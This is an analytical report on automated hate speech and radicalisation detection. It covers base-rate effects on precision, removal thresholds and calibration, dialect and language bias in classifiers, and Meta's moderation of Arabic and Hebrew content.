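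None of the datasets above records this. The call for action in COUNTER is the annotators' estimate of how strongly a post urges its readers to act. In the collection by Gaikwad and colleagues, "radicalisation" names a group of words. One of their examples of a radicalising text is a claim that IS wants to destroy every nation-state. It came from an IS sympathiser, but an opponent could have posted it as a warning.

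Talat, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2025), in *Pathways to Radicalisation*, argue that searching for individual radicalising posts is a mistake. Like the EU, they treat radicalisation as a process, and they point out that friends, events, videos, memes and podcasts drive it as well as text. They recommend tracking how users change over time and which events precede the change. Theirs is a position paper without experiments, but the argument is hard to refute. A post can at most be a sign that its author has already reached some point in that process, and it gives little information about how the author got there or whom the post will influence.

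Lahnala, Varadarajan and colleagues (2025) tried to follow people in this way in *Unifying the Extremes*. They took 89 statements from psychological questionnaires about nationalism, authoritarianism, violent intentions and similar traits, measured how closely each post resembled each statement, and reduced the results to 11 scores. They then compared 82 Reddit users who later became regular members of incel forums with 100 others who had joined some new forum.

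Using only what people had written beforehand, the program could tell the future incels from the others slightly better than chance 10 months before they joined (an AUC above 0.6, where 0.5 is chance). Three to four months before they joined, the AUC was about 0.9. One user's posts show how gradual the change can be. Five months before joining, he was mildly frustrated about dating, and his posts contained nothing extremist for a classifier to detect. A few months after joining he was using dehumanising words for women, and by six to ten months his posts were violent.

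The result is promising, but the study uses joining a forum as a proxy for radicalisation. Most of what the program detected may be ordinary unhappiness about relationships, which many people express without joining an incel forum, and the comparison group wasn't made up of lonely men who hadn't joined one. The two groups' posts also come from partly different years. Resemblance to a questionnaire item can be misleading too. For example, one woman wrote that she would treat unattractive people especially well if she worked with the public, and the program gave her a high score for being cold and calculating.

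The future incels' scores rose before they joined the forum and then levelled off. This suggests that the forum attracted people who were already changing, though the study cannot show what would have happened if they had not joined.

Judging people by many posts has a clear statistical advantage. The Wikiquote classifier flagged 97% of terrorist statements and 5% of others. Since a quarter of the terrorists' statements were terrorist, it would flag about 28% of a terrorist's statements and 5% of anyone else's. If an analyst looked at ten statements per person and investigated anyone with at least three flags, this would catch 56% of the terrorists and only about 1% of the others, assuming the errors are independent. Investigating anyone with at least one flag would catch 96% of the terrorists but also 40% of everyone else.

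The errors are unlikely to be independent, however. A reporter who covers terrorism will trigger the same false alarm repeatedly, and more posts will raise the program's confidence in the wrong result. Lane and colleagues propose a more elaborate version of this approach, in which a tracking method developed for sensor data treats each statement as an imprecise reading of the speaker's state of mind. They tried it on Osama bin Laden's statements, which lagged behind his actions. The program's estimate moved from extremist to terrorist after 2001, although al-Qaeda had already bombed two American embassies in 1998.

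The strongest evidence on who moves from extremist views to action comes from *Online Signals of Extremist Mobilization* (Brown, Smith and colleagues, 2024, *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*). The study analysed 119,473 social media posts by 26 people who went on to take right-wing extremist action and 48 who held similar views but did not. Talk of violent action and logistics distinguished the two groups, but ideological or hateful content did not.

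A perfect detector of extremist or hateful posts would therefore have flagged both groups alike. With 74 people, the study could have missed a modest difference in ideological content. It also compared extremists only with other extremists, so ideology may still help to separate them from the general public. Talk of logistics is less useful for that, because people planning a camping trip also discuss routes, equipment and meeting places. It becomes a warning sign mainly when the people involved already support violence, which a program that processes one post at a time can seldom detect.

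## What the error rates mean across a whole platform

A large platform handles far more posts than any test collection holds, and almost none of them are hateful. A classifier with an error rate that looks tiny in a test can therefore flag more harmless posts than hateful ones.

A hypothetical platform has 100 million posts a day, of which 0.1%, or 100,000, are hateful. Its classifier finds 80,000 of these (80%) and misses 20,000. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 99.9 million posts, it makes 999,000 false flags, and its precision is 7.4% (80,000 out of 1,079,000). If it wrongly flags only 0.01% of them, it makes 9,990 false flags, and its precision is 89%.

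Let π be the share of posts that are hateful, r the share of those that the classifier finds, and f the share of other posts that it wrongly flags. Precision is then πr / (πr + (1 − π)f). With these figures, πr is 0.08%, so f must stay below about 0.08% for most flags to be right.

This calculation treats all non-hateful posts alike, but classifiers wrongly flag abusive posts far more often than harmless ones. Suppose 1% of posts are abusive (Founta and colleagues estimated 0.1% to 3% for tweets). If the classifier labels 5% of them hateful, as the 2017 classifier of Davidson and colleagues did, that adds 50,000 false flags, and precision falls from 89% to 57%. The table shows how the result changes with the mix of posts, for a classifier that finds 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of abusive posts and 0.01% of harmless ones.

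| Hateful posts | Abusive posts | Correct flags | False flags, abusive | False flags, harmless | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 80,000 | 5,000 | 9,980 | 84% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 80,000 | 50,000 | 9,890 | 57% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 80,000 | 150,000 | 9,690 | 33% |
| 0.02% | 1% | 16,000 | 50,000 | 9,898 | 21% |

Flagging fewer harmless posts would hardly improve precision. Even if the classifier in the second row never flagged a harmless post, its precision would be only 62%.

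The 5% rate may be too high, because nearly all the tweets in the Davidson collection contain a slur or swear word, and a classifier would probably make fewer mistakes on milder abuse. But GPT-6 Sol labelled 42% of the abusive posts in HateXplain as hateful, so the rate could also be too low. Neither figure comes from a random sample of a platform's posts.

### Why test collections hide the problem

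Test collections contain a larger share of hostile posts than platforms do, which makes precision look much better than it would be on a platform. *Automatic Detection of Online Jihadist Hate Speech* (2018) reports a precision and a recall of 82% on a test set that was half jihadist tweets and half safe ones, which implies that the classifier wrongly flagged about 18% of the safe tweets. If a platform had 1,000 safe tweets for every jihadist one, the classifier would wrongly flag about 17,700 tweets for every 82 it flagged correctly, a precision below 0.5%. According to the paper, there are probably thousands of safe tweets for each hateful one in real life.

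Test collections are also too small to measure the error rates that matter. The Davidson collection has 4,163 harmless tweets. Even if a classifier got every one of them right, its true error rate on harmless posts could be as high as 0.07%, because a classifier with that rate would have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 4,163 posts. On the invented platform, an error rate of 0.07% on non-hateful posts would produce 70,000 false flags a day and a precision of 53%. A classifier with a perfect result on the harmless tweets could therefore be right in nearly all of its flags on the platform, or in only about half.

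Two studies tested classifiers on representative samples instead. *NaijaHate* (2024) found that 0.16% of Nigerian tweets were hateful, compared with 31% of the posts in English hate speech collections. On representative tweets, the classifiers reached an average precision of 34%. Average precision is calculated by ranking the tweets by classifier score, then averaging the precision at each hateful tweet in the ranking. A random ranking would score about 0.16%, so the classifiers did far better than chance, but *NaijaHate* still concludes that automated moderation is unfeasible at that level.

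*HateDay* (2024), which used tweets representative of a single day on Twitter, also found that academic datasets and tests built from artificial sentences greatly overestimate how well classifiers perform. This is partly because hate speech is rare on the platform, and partly because the targets of hate there differ from those in academic research. Political hate, for example, is more common on Twitter than its share of the research suggests, and classifiers did better where the targets matched. Google's Perspective did better than the academic classifiers, and *HateDay* attributes this to Google having optimised it for real-world use.

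Hateful posts can be rare even among accounts chosen as suspicious. *Tangled Web* (Comerford, Davey and colleagues, 2023), a study for the British regulator Ofcom, covered 2.5 million messages from 768 accounts, groups and channels selected for promoting terrorism, extremism, hate or harmful conspiracy theories. The researchers' software found 2,260 hateful messages and 5,371 offensive ones. They reported explicit hate in 0.35% of messages, but 2,260 out of 2.5 million is 0.09%. They set a high threshold for labelling a message hateful, so the software probably missed a lot of implied hate.

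### Published figures for prevalence

Facebook's first published estimate of how often users see hate speech matches the rate on the invented platform. Culliford's *Facebook estimates hate speech seen in 1 out of 1000 views* (Reuters, 2020) reports that the company found hate speech in 10 to 11 of every 10,000 views. Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) gives a figure of about 5 in 10,000. In July 2026 Benjamin Good, Meta's global director of core policy, told an Australian royal commission on antisemitism that roughly 0.02% of content was hateful conduct, according to Michael West Media's *How online hate speech slips through the cracks at Meta* (2026). LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, reports that another witness, Andre Oboler, cited a Meta figure of 0.01% of views for antisemitic content.

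These percentages can't simply replace π in the formula. Meta estimates the share of views that showed violating content (*Prevalence*, 2025), so a hateful post that it deletes before anyone sees it does not count. The share of new posts that are hateful could therefore be higher than 0.02%, or lower if hateful posts get more views than others.

The estimates are also imprecise because hateful views are rare. At a prevalence of 0.02%, a simple random sample of 100,000 views would contain about 20 hateful ones, which gives a 95% range of roughly 0.01% to 0.03%. Meta narrows the range by sampling more heavily where it expects violations. Reviewers' mistakes matter more when violations are rare. If they wrongly called one harmless view in 10,000 hateful, the estimate would rise from 0.02% to 0.03%.

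The recent stability of Meta's figure is hard to interpret. In January 2025 Meta stopped searching automatically for most hateful posts and began to rely on user reports. The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content* reports that Facebook's removals for hate fell 79%, from 5.8 million in the last quarter of 2024 to 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025. Yet Meta says that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not rise during 2025, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026).

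The Online Hate Prevention Institute argues in *Is Meta underreporting hate speech?* that either users would never have seen most of the posts Meta used to remove, or Meta's prevalence metric misses much of the hate they do see. There are at least two other possibilities. Many of the earlier removals may have been mistakes, as Meta's complaints about over-enforcement suggest. Meta also changed its rules at the same time to allow some posts about immigrants and LGBTQ people, as Engadget notes in *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, so those posts no longer count towards prevalence. Good said he did not know when he was asked for a plausible explanation.

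Even a small percentage can mean many views. The institute Oboler runs calculates that Australian Facebook users each see about 5.8 hateful posts a year. It puts the worldwide total at 5.8 billion views, but at the Australian rate Facebook's 3 billion users would see about 17 billion.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the company's precision across all its rules at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. This doesn't contradict the low figures in the table. If one removal in 100 was for hate, the precision of those removals could be anywhere from 0 to 100% and change the overall figure by at most a point. Meta also says in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. On the invented platform, 0.1% would be 100,000 posts a day, as many as there are hateful posts.

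### When to remove a post

A platform has to decide how sure it should be before it removes a post. Let p be the probability that the post is hateful, C1 the cost of removing a post wrongly, and C2 the cost of leaving a hateful post up. Removing the post has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1, and leaving it up has an expected cost of p × C2. Removal is cheaper when

(1 − p) × C1 < p × C2, which rearranges to p > C1 / (C1 + C2).

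If a wrongful removal is four times as bad as a missed post, the platform should remove a post only when the probability that it is abusive or radicalising is above 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8. Counting the harm of a missed post as 1, removal at a probability of 0.9 has an expected harm of 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 and leaving the post up has an expected harm of 0.9, so the platform should remove it. At 0.7 the figures are 1.2 and 0.7, so it should leave the post up. The usual threshold of 0.5 is right only if both mistakes are equally bad. How bad each mistake is is a value judgment that a classifier's output cannot settle.

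Human review is a third option. Suppose a review counts as a loss of 0.1 on the same scale and the reviewer always decides correctly. Review then has the lowest expected loss whenever p is between 0.1 and 0.975, so the platform would remove posts automatically only when p is above 0.975.

The rule also applies to a batch of posts, with precision in place of p. With the 4-to-1 ratio, removing every flagged post does less harm than removing none only if precision is above 80%. In the first calculation, precision is 89%. If each missed post counts as 1 and each wrongful removal as 4, removing every flagged post gives a total harm of 9,990 × 4 + 20,000 = 59,960, compared with 100,000 for removing none. Once the 50,000 abusive posts are among the flags, precision falls to 57% and the total rises to 259,560, so confusing abusive posts with hateful ones is enough to make automatic removal worse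 than no removal. The platform could still remove only the highest-scoring posts, but it would catch fewer hateful ones.

### Scores that match real frequencies

The threshold works only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its scores are real probabilities. For example, about 80% of the posts it scores at 0.8 should be hateful. A classifier trained on a collection full of hostile posts will not be calibrated on a platform, where hate is much rarer, and its scores will be too high.

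The size of the error is easiest to calculate with odds, p / (1 − p). Suppose a classifier is calibrated on a collection in which 31% of posts are hateful, which is odds of 0.449. On a platform where 0.1% are hateful, the odds are 0.001, about 450 times lower. A score of 0.8 means odds of 4, and dividing by 450 gives 0.009, so a post with that score has less than a 1% chance of being hateful. A post would need a score of about 0.9994 to have a true probability of 0.8.

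This correction assumes that hateful and non-hateful posts on the platform resemble those in the collection, but the results of *HateDay* cast doubt on that. A safer method is to draw random posts from each band of scores, have trained reviewers label them, and use the share they find hateful as the probability for that band. Labelling about 250 posts in a band would measure a share near 80% to within 5 points.

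Calibration also goes out of date. If hateful posts tripled after a terrorist attack and nothing else changed, posts that used to have a 0.8 chance of being hateful would have a 0.92 chance, and the old threshold would leave up many posts that the platform should remove.

Relying on user reports also changes the mix of posts that the classifier checks. Suppose users report 100,000 posts, of which 10% are hateful, 50% abusive and 40% harmless. With the error rates in the table, the classifier flags 8,000 hateful posts, 2,500 abusive ones and 4 harmless ones, for a precision of 76%. Checking only reported posts nearly eliminates false flags on harmless posts, but people also report posts that are merely rude, so the classifier still mistakes some abusive posts for hateful ones. It also misses every hateful post that nobody reports.

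### Same penalty or different penalties

Confusing abusive with hateful posts matters much less if the platform treats both the same way. Suppose it removes both. The 50,000 abusive posts that the classifier called hateful would then be removed anyway, so 130,000 of its 139,890 flags lead to the right action. That is 93%, compared with a precision of 57% for the hateful label. If the classifier also labelled 15,000 of the 20,000 missed hateful posts abusive, the platform would remove those too, and only 5,000 hateful posts would stay up. However, users whose posts were mislabelled would still get the wrong reason for the removal, and the platform's statistics would overstate the amount of hate.

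The threshold should therefore apply to the combined probability of all the categories that carry the penalty. For example, a classifier might give a post a probability of 0.50 of being hateful, 0.48 of being abusive and 0.02 of being harmless. If the platform removes both hateful and abusive posts, the probability that the post deserves removal is 0.98, well above the threshold of 0.8. If it removes only hateful posts and puts a warning on abusive ones, that probability is 0.50, so the platform should not remove the post, even though the post almost certainly breaks a rule.

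The result depends on the penalty for wrongly removing an abusive post. The total of 259,560 used a penalty of 4, the same as for removing a harmless post. If the penalty is 1, because the abusive post deserved a warning anyway, the total falls to 109,560, close to the 100,000 for taking no action.

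## Who is harmed by wrong removals and by missed posts

Classifiers make more errors on some groups of users than on others, which the calculations in the previous section did not account for. Several of the groups they wrongly flag most often are ones that hate-speech rules exist to protect. Most of the evidence comes from tests of how often classifiers wrongly flag posts, and there is much less on how often platforms have wrongly removed them.

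### African American English

African American English is a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. Not all African Americans use it, and some people who aren't African American do. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, used a program that estimates a tweet's dialect from its words. They trained one neural network on the Davidson tweets and another on the Founta tweets, then tested each on other tweets from the same collection. For each category, the table gives the share of tweets belonging elsewhere that the network wrongly put in it.

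| Error | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, wrongly labelled abusive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson, wrongly labelled hateful | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| Davidson, wrongly labelled harmless | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Founta, wrongly labelled abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Founta, wrongly labelled hateful | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Founta, wrongly labelled harmless | 4.2% | 30.5% |

Both networks wrongly flagged tweets as abusive far more often when they were in African American English, and let bad tweets pass as harmless far more often when they were in white-aligned English. Overall accuracy hides this, and on the Davidson tweets it was higher for African American English (94.3%) than for white-aligned English (87.5%). The network wrongly flagged 46.3% of the African American English tweets that were not abusive, yet misclassified only 5.7% of all the African American English tweets.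 At most about 12% of them can therefore have been anything other than abusive, since 46.3% of 12.3% is 5.7%. This means that the network could be accurate by calling nearly all of them abusive, and that the 46.3% rests on rather few tweets.

The gap is mostly in the abusive label, so it does little harm on a platform that removes only hateful posts.

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained word-count classifiers on five collections, including one that two of them had helped build in 2017. They ran the classifiers on samples from 1.1 million tweets by users who mostly wrote African American English and 14.5 million by users who mostly wrote white-aligned English. The classifier trained on the 2017 collection labelled 17.3% of the African American English tweets abusive, against 6.5% of the white-aligned tweets,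 and 4.9% hateful, against 1.9%. In 9 of the 11 such comparisons across the five classifiers, the rate was significantly higher for African American English. Nobody had labelled these tweets by hand, so some of the flags may have been right. The gap usually shrank but did not vanish when the researchers compared only tweets that contained the same swear word or slur.

Keyword shortcuts explain part of the gap, since one reclaimed slur appeared in 2.25% of the first group's tweets and 0.15% of the second's. The labels contribute too. Sap and colleagues had five people judge each of 1,351 tweets and varied what the judges knew. When the judges saw only the text of a tweet in African American English, they answered 42.5% of the time that it could offend somebody. That fell to 33.1% when the researchers also named the dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked the judges to think about the writer's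 likely race. Three quarters of the judges were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

Later tests of other systems have found similar gaps. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested filters that check requests to image generators, and it improved on older studies by comparing the same harmless request in several dialects. One filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless requests in standard English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. Its rate for Indian English was about the same as for standard English, and its rate for Jamaican English was only 8.0%, so unfamiliar grammar alone does not trigger it. Another filter missed more harmful requests when they were in dialect.

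In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used open classifier. On average, it scored African American English 1.8 times as high as standard English for toxicity and 8.8 times as high for "identity hate". We can infer little about removals from these ratios, because a rise in the average score from 0.5% to 4.4% would also be a factor of 8.8 and might not push any posts over the removal threshold.

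Large language models have related problems, although the evidence comes from other tasks. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models, which score answers when developers train chatbots, matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on African American English. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and Pooja C., 2026) measured how strongly models linked racial stereotypes to tweets with the same intent in two dialects. The bias got worse when the prompt named the dialect. Human judges had become more lenient when told the dialect, so a platform can't assume that telling a model will also help.

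### LGBTQ users and people who answer hate

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, describe a 2021 study that ran the tweets of well-known American drag queens through a popular toxicity-scoring service. A significant number of their accounts scored as more toxic than white nationalists' accounts. Drag queens trade mock insults as a way of coping with hostility, and the service had no information about who was speaking to whom. Hemphill found that white nationalists swear less than most people online. The study compared scores and does not show that Twitter removed anything.

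In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five moderation services that companies can buy or use for free, two from Google and one each from OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, with about five million queries drawn from four datasets. The services often relied on the name of a group, such as "black", to predict hate, so they flagged too many harmless posts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ people. They also flagged too many reclaimed slurs and too much counter-speech, which has to name the group under attack. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others. The share of posts that users lost is unknown, because at least some of the versions tested date from 2023 and platforms set their own thresholds.

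Classifiers also rely on group names as a shortcut. An older study, described by Davidson and colleagues in their 2019 paper, found that Google's Perspective gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score because "gay" was mostly used as an insult in its training comments.

### Hate that stays up

A classifier learns only from languages in which people have labelled posts. In 2019 Facebook's moderation software covered 4 of India's 22 official languages, according to *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*. MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), which draws on internal company documents, reports that Facebook's moderators never flagged anti-Muslim hate speech by a Hindu nationalist group because the company lacked staff and filters with knowledge of Hindi and Bengali. In Myanmar, Facebook failed to stop hate speech against the Rohingya,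 a Muslim minority. Sabadin and colleagues cite an assessment commissioned by Facebook, which concluded that before 2018 the company had not done enough to prevent people from using the platform to incite violence there. They also cite similar criticism by Amnesty International over the Tigrayans in Ethiopia.

These are strong evidence that the gaps existed and that the company knew of them, but they don't give a recall figure for any language or show how much of the violence would have happened anyway.

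Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, from a keyword list to two recent multilingual models, on hateful and harmless sentences with similar wording in eleven languages. They compared each system with a single native speaker of each language, and the system did worse in 51 of the 55 comparisons. The more capable systems did better than the others in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters, so the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages widened as the systems improved. Two of the three researchers work for an online safety company, and the test sentences are artificial, but anyone can repeat the test because the systems and sentences are public.

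They also point out that if researchers report only wrongful flags, a system can look fairest in the language it handles worst. For example, a program that never flags anything in Somali makes no wrongful flags in that language, but it also leaves up every Somali-language attack on Somali speakers.

The other large gap is hate without slurs. All five services in Hartmann and colleagues' audit missed too much of it, especially when it targeted LGBTQ people. One racist sentence in their test material claims that people's worth correlates with the melanin in their skin, without using a slur or naming a group. Datasets collected by keyword contain almost no posts like this.

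Much less is known about what missed posts do to the people they attack. The research that Hartmann and colleagues review links hate speech to silence, exclusion, discrimination and violence, and suggests that subtle hate can hurt as much as open hate. Users who see that a platform leaves hate up feel less safe, and some leave. Wrongful removal can have similar effects: people whose posts about disability were removed began to censor themselves or withdrew. But this work mostly concerns hate speech or moderation in general, and doesn't isolate the effect of a post that software should have caught. A platform could estimate that effect by setting a stricter threshold for a random set of users and later asking them how safe they felt.

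Average exposure is a poor guide to this harm. The estimate in the previous section was 5.8 hateful posts a year for each Australian Facebook user. If a group made up 1% of users and saw half of those posts, each member would see 290 a year. Meta could measure how uneven exposure is, but Meta (2025) reports that the company has dropped a plan to track hate by the group it targets, citing limited resources.

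### Arabic and Hebrew on Facebook and Instagram

The best-documented case of both wrong removals and missed posts on one platform dates from May 2021, when fighting broke out between Israel and Hamas. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, recommended an independent check for bias in Arabic and Hebrew moderation. Meta hired BSR, a sustainable-business consultancy, which interviewed staff and users, examined individual removals and internal data, and published its review in September 2022.

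BSR concluded that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic content than Hebrew content per user, and that it left up more Hebrew content that broke the rules. It found errors in the other direction too, including praise of Hamas that stayed up and Israeli accounts that Meta restricted by mistake. It found no sign of intentional bias, and gave several causes for the difference:

- Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic and none in Hebrew. It had also lost Hebrew-speaking staff and moderators in the weeks before the fighting.
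- The Arabic classifier was probably less accurate on Palestinian Arabic. That dialect is less common, and the classifier had learned from the decisions of reviewers who often did not know it.
- American law bans support for listed terrorist organisations, and the lists focus heavily on Muslim groups. Hamas governed Gaza, so Palestinians could hardly discuss their politics without naming a banned organisation, and the penalties for praising one were steep.
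- The number of cases rose up to tenfold on peak days, and Meta had too few reviewers in either language.

The first cause alone can produce both errors. Suppose each language has a million posts, and 1,000 of them break the rules. In one language, a classifier finds 80% of those and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest, so Meta removes 800 posts correctly and about 500 wrongly, and misses 200. In the other, Meta relies on user reports, which identify only 200 of the posts that break the rules, so it removes almost nothing wrongly but misses 800.

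BSR said its review was neither an audit nor a certification, and it published no error rates. Nobody knew how much content in each language broke the rules, so a higher rate of removals per user could partly reflect a higher rate of violations. Still, BSR saw internal data that no outside researcher had, and because Meta had commissioned the review, BSR had little reason to exaggerate Meta's faults.

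BSR made 21 recommendations. Meta counted 16 as fully implemented by June 2025. The table shows what it did about five of them.

| Recommendation | What Meta reported |
|---|---|
| Build a working Hebrew classifier | Launched by September 2022 |
| Send Arabic posts to reviewers who know the dialect | Running since November 2024 |
| Make penalties fit the violation | By 2024, no strike for unclear references to the most serious banned groups' ideologies or attacks |
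| Tell users exactly how a post broke a rule | No further action |
| Track hate by the group it targets | No further action |

BSR also asked Meta to consider a classifier for each Arabic dialect. Meta chose instead to add software that recognises the dialect (Meta, 2023). The later routing depends on this software. Meta (2024) says it narrowed its ban on praise for dangerous organisations after hearing that the old definition was too broad. It also says it added Hebrew moderation after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

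Not all the changes worked as planned. According to the Middle East Institute, Meta admitted internally shortly after that attack that it was not using the Hebrew classifier on Instagram comments, because it had too little data. In 2024 The Guardian obtained internal documents on Hebrew moderation. Extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT* indicate that Meta did not measure precision for Hebrew as it did for Arabic, though Meta replied that Hebrew-speaking reviewers and auditors check its accuracy. The documents also showed that moderators had to remove "boycott Jewish shops" and "boycott Muslim shops" but allow "boycott Arab stores", a difference in the rules that even a perfect classifier would reproduce.

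Campaign groups say that the imbalance persists. ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine*, published two years after the review, says that Meta still removed too much about Palestine while inflammatory Hebrew posts spread unchecked. 7amleh's *Meta's Role in Amplifying Harmful Content Against Palestinians During Genocide in Gaza* (2025) makes the same complaint about Hebrew incitement. The Express Tribune's *Report accuses Meta of systematically suppressing Palestinian content* (2026) reports 3,520 suspensions, restrictions and cases of reduced visibility. That count shows that the problem did not end in 2021, but not whether the rate rose or fell, because it leaves out how many posts people published and how many of the restrictions were correct. Error rates for both languages, measured the same way before and after the changes, would answer that question.

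### Journalists, evidence and suspended accounts

Filters for terrorist content can mistake reporting or criticism for support. For example, a broadcaster criticised a cleric in Egyptian Arabic, and Facebook's software flagged the posts as promoting terrorism. *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*, which describes the case, also quotes an internal document, according to which the algorithms for Arabic terrorist content in the Middle East and North Africa were wrong 77% of the time. This figure probably covers only the posts that the algorithms flagged, which would make their precision 23%. It can hardly cover all posts, since a program that flagged nothing would be wrong far less often.

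BSR describes two other errors from May 2021, both of which Meta corrected. A contractor's employee copied terms from an American sanctions list into Facebook's list of blocked hashtags. The sanctions list included the Al Aqsa Brigade, so #AlAqsa disappeared from search results while people were using it to discuss the Al-Aqsa Mosque. WhatsApp also disabled the accounts of some journalists and academics when it acted against banned organisations' groups, presumably because they had joined the groups to follow those organisations. The WhatsApp error is the same mistake as labelling every tweet from a listed account as extremist.

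Wrongful removal can also destroy evidence. BSR counted this among the harms because Meta had no legal duty to keep content that might later help victims in court. Meta has since set up a way for international courts to ask it to keep data for longer. But a court can only ask for posts it knows about, and software may remove a video before many people have seen it. Neither BSR nor Meta estimates how much has been lost. *Instagram Censored Image of Gaza Hospital Bombing, Claims It's Too Sexual* (Biddle, 2023) reports one case in which Instagram and Facebook used their rules on sexual content to take down photographs said to show the bombing of a hospital in Gaza.

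A wrong removal can also lead to account restrictions, because Meta gives an account a strike when it removes a post and restricts accounts that collect enough strikes. BSR found that strikes from wrongful removals reduced the reach of activists and journalists, and that they stayed on record unless the user appealed. Two strikes were enough to stop a Facebook user from posting until February 2023, when Meta raised the limit to seven. Suppose two users each publish 1,000 posts while their strikes still count, neither appeals, and Meta wrongly removes 0.2% of one user's posts and 0.4% of the other's. Under the old limit, 59% of users with the lower error rate and 91% of those with the higher rate would lose the right to post. Under the new limit, 0.45% and 11% would. The change spares most people, but doubling the error rate now makes a user about 24 times as likely to lose the right to post,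 compared with 1.5 times before, so a modest bias in a classifier can become a large bias in suspensions.

Several suspensions made news in 2026, but few concerned hate speech. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, reports that Meta restricted a Brazilian presidential campaign, the No Kings protest coalition and a candidate for the US Senate, and blamed errors in its systems each time. The No Kings suspension came from a security system, not from a classifier misreading a post. The system had reacted to the accounts' "reading" activity, which Meta linked to a Claude AI tool, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026).

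凤凰网's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), a Chinese account of a New York Times investigation, describes an English teacher with nearly a million followers. Meta marked her accounts for deletion for fraud and rejected her appeal a week later. Software increasingly handles appeals as well as bans, and Bell (2026), in *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*, reports that the board has "due process concerns". Meta says its new AI tools make 13% fewer errors than its staff and find 10% more violations, and that older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. Even if both claims are true, a system that makes fewer mistakes overall can still leave a wrongly banned user with nobody to talk to.

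### What it costs to reduce the bias

One remedy is to change the training labels. The experiment by Sap and colleagues suggests that annotators who know the dialect would produce fairer labels, but the researchers did not train a classifier on the new labels. Another remedy is to change how the classifier learns. In *Hate speech detection and racial bias mitigation in social media*, Mozafari, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2020) fine-tuned BERT in the usual way, and it flagged more tweets in African American English as racist, sexist, hateful or offensive. They then gave less weight in training to tweets with phrases that strongly predicted one label, so that BERT would rely less on those phrases, and the gap fell significantly. They also mention an earlier method that reduced bias without much loss of performance by having a classifier learn from more general terms in place of the words it stereotyped.

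A debiased classifier that loses a few points of accuracy may have improved, because the test labels usually carry the same bias as the training labels. Suppose that 42.5% of a set of tweets are abusive according to the ordinary labels, but annotators who know the dialect label 33.1% abusive, as in the answers that Sap and colleagues collected. A classifier that matched the second group perfectly would disagree with the ordinary labels on at least 9.4% of the tweets, and a test on those labels would count each disagreement as an error.

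However, extra training on HateCheck's matched sentences, described earlier, lowered BERT's scores on real tweets, partly because it learned new shortcuts. Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned language models to treat the two dialects alike. This reduced the average gap for some stereotypes when the models received one tweet at a time, but the gains were inconsistent when they received both versions of a tweet together.

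Raising the threshold for posts in a dialect is simpler and needs no retraining. Sabadin and colleagues object that it also weakens protection for the people who use the dialect, since much of the abuse they receive may be in it. Suppose raising the threshold for one dialect cuts wrongful flags from 400 to 200 a day and correct flags from 800 to 650. At the earlier ratio, where one wrongful removal counts as much as four missed posts, this prevents 800 units of harm from wrongful removals and adds 150 from missed posts, so total harm falls. But the 150 extra missed posts mostly hurt different people from the 200 who keep their posts, and some of the people hurt may value protection more than the ratio reflects.

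## How much platforms should let classifiers decide

Even if a platform can't eliminate its classifier's errors, it can limit what the classifier does without human review. Some companies want software to make most decisions. Other people would let it act alone only on clear or severe violations, or would use it only to choose which posts moderators read first.

### Automating widely

The main argument for automating most decisions is volume. According to Meta, people produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, far more than any staff could read. Platforms also need to act quickly. In March 2019 a gunman streamed on Facebook as he murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and millions of people saw the video while Facebook and YouTube struggled to keep it offline.

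Meta now makes this case more fully than any other large platform. In March, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would give more enforcement work to advanced AI systems and rely less on outside contractors. It argues that AI "doesn't replace human judgment" but applies it more consistently. The new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the old ones covered about 80 languages. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) adds that the company compares each model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and deploys the model only if it consistently outperforms current methods.

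The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, opposes replacing human reviewers but counts sparing them as the main benefit of automation. It says they view horrific material for little pay, often with devastating effects on their mental health, and that the people who train the models face much the same material. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) notes that many of them now look set to lose their jobs to those models.

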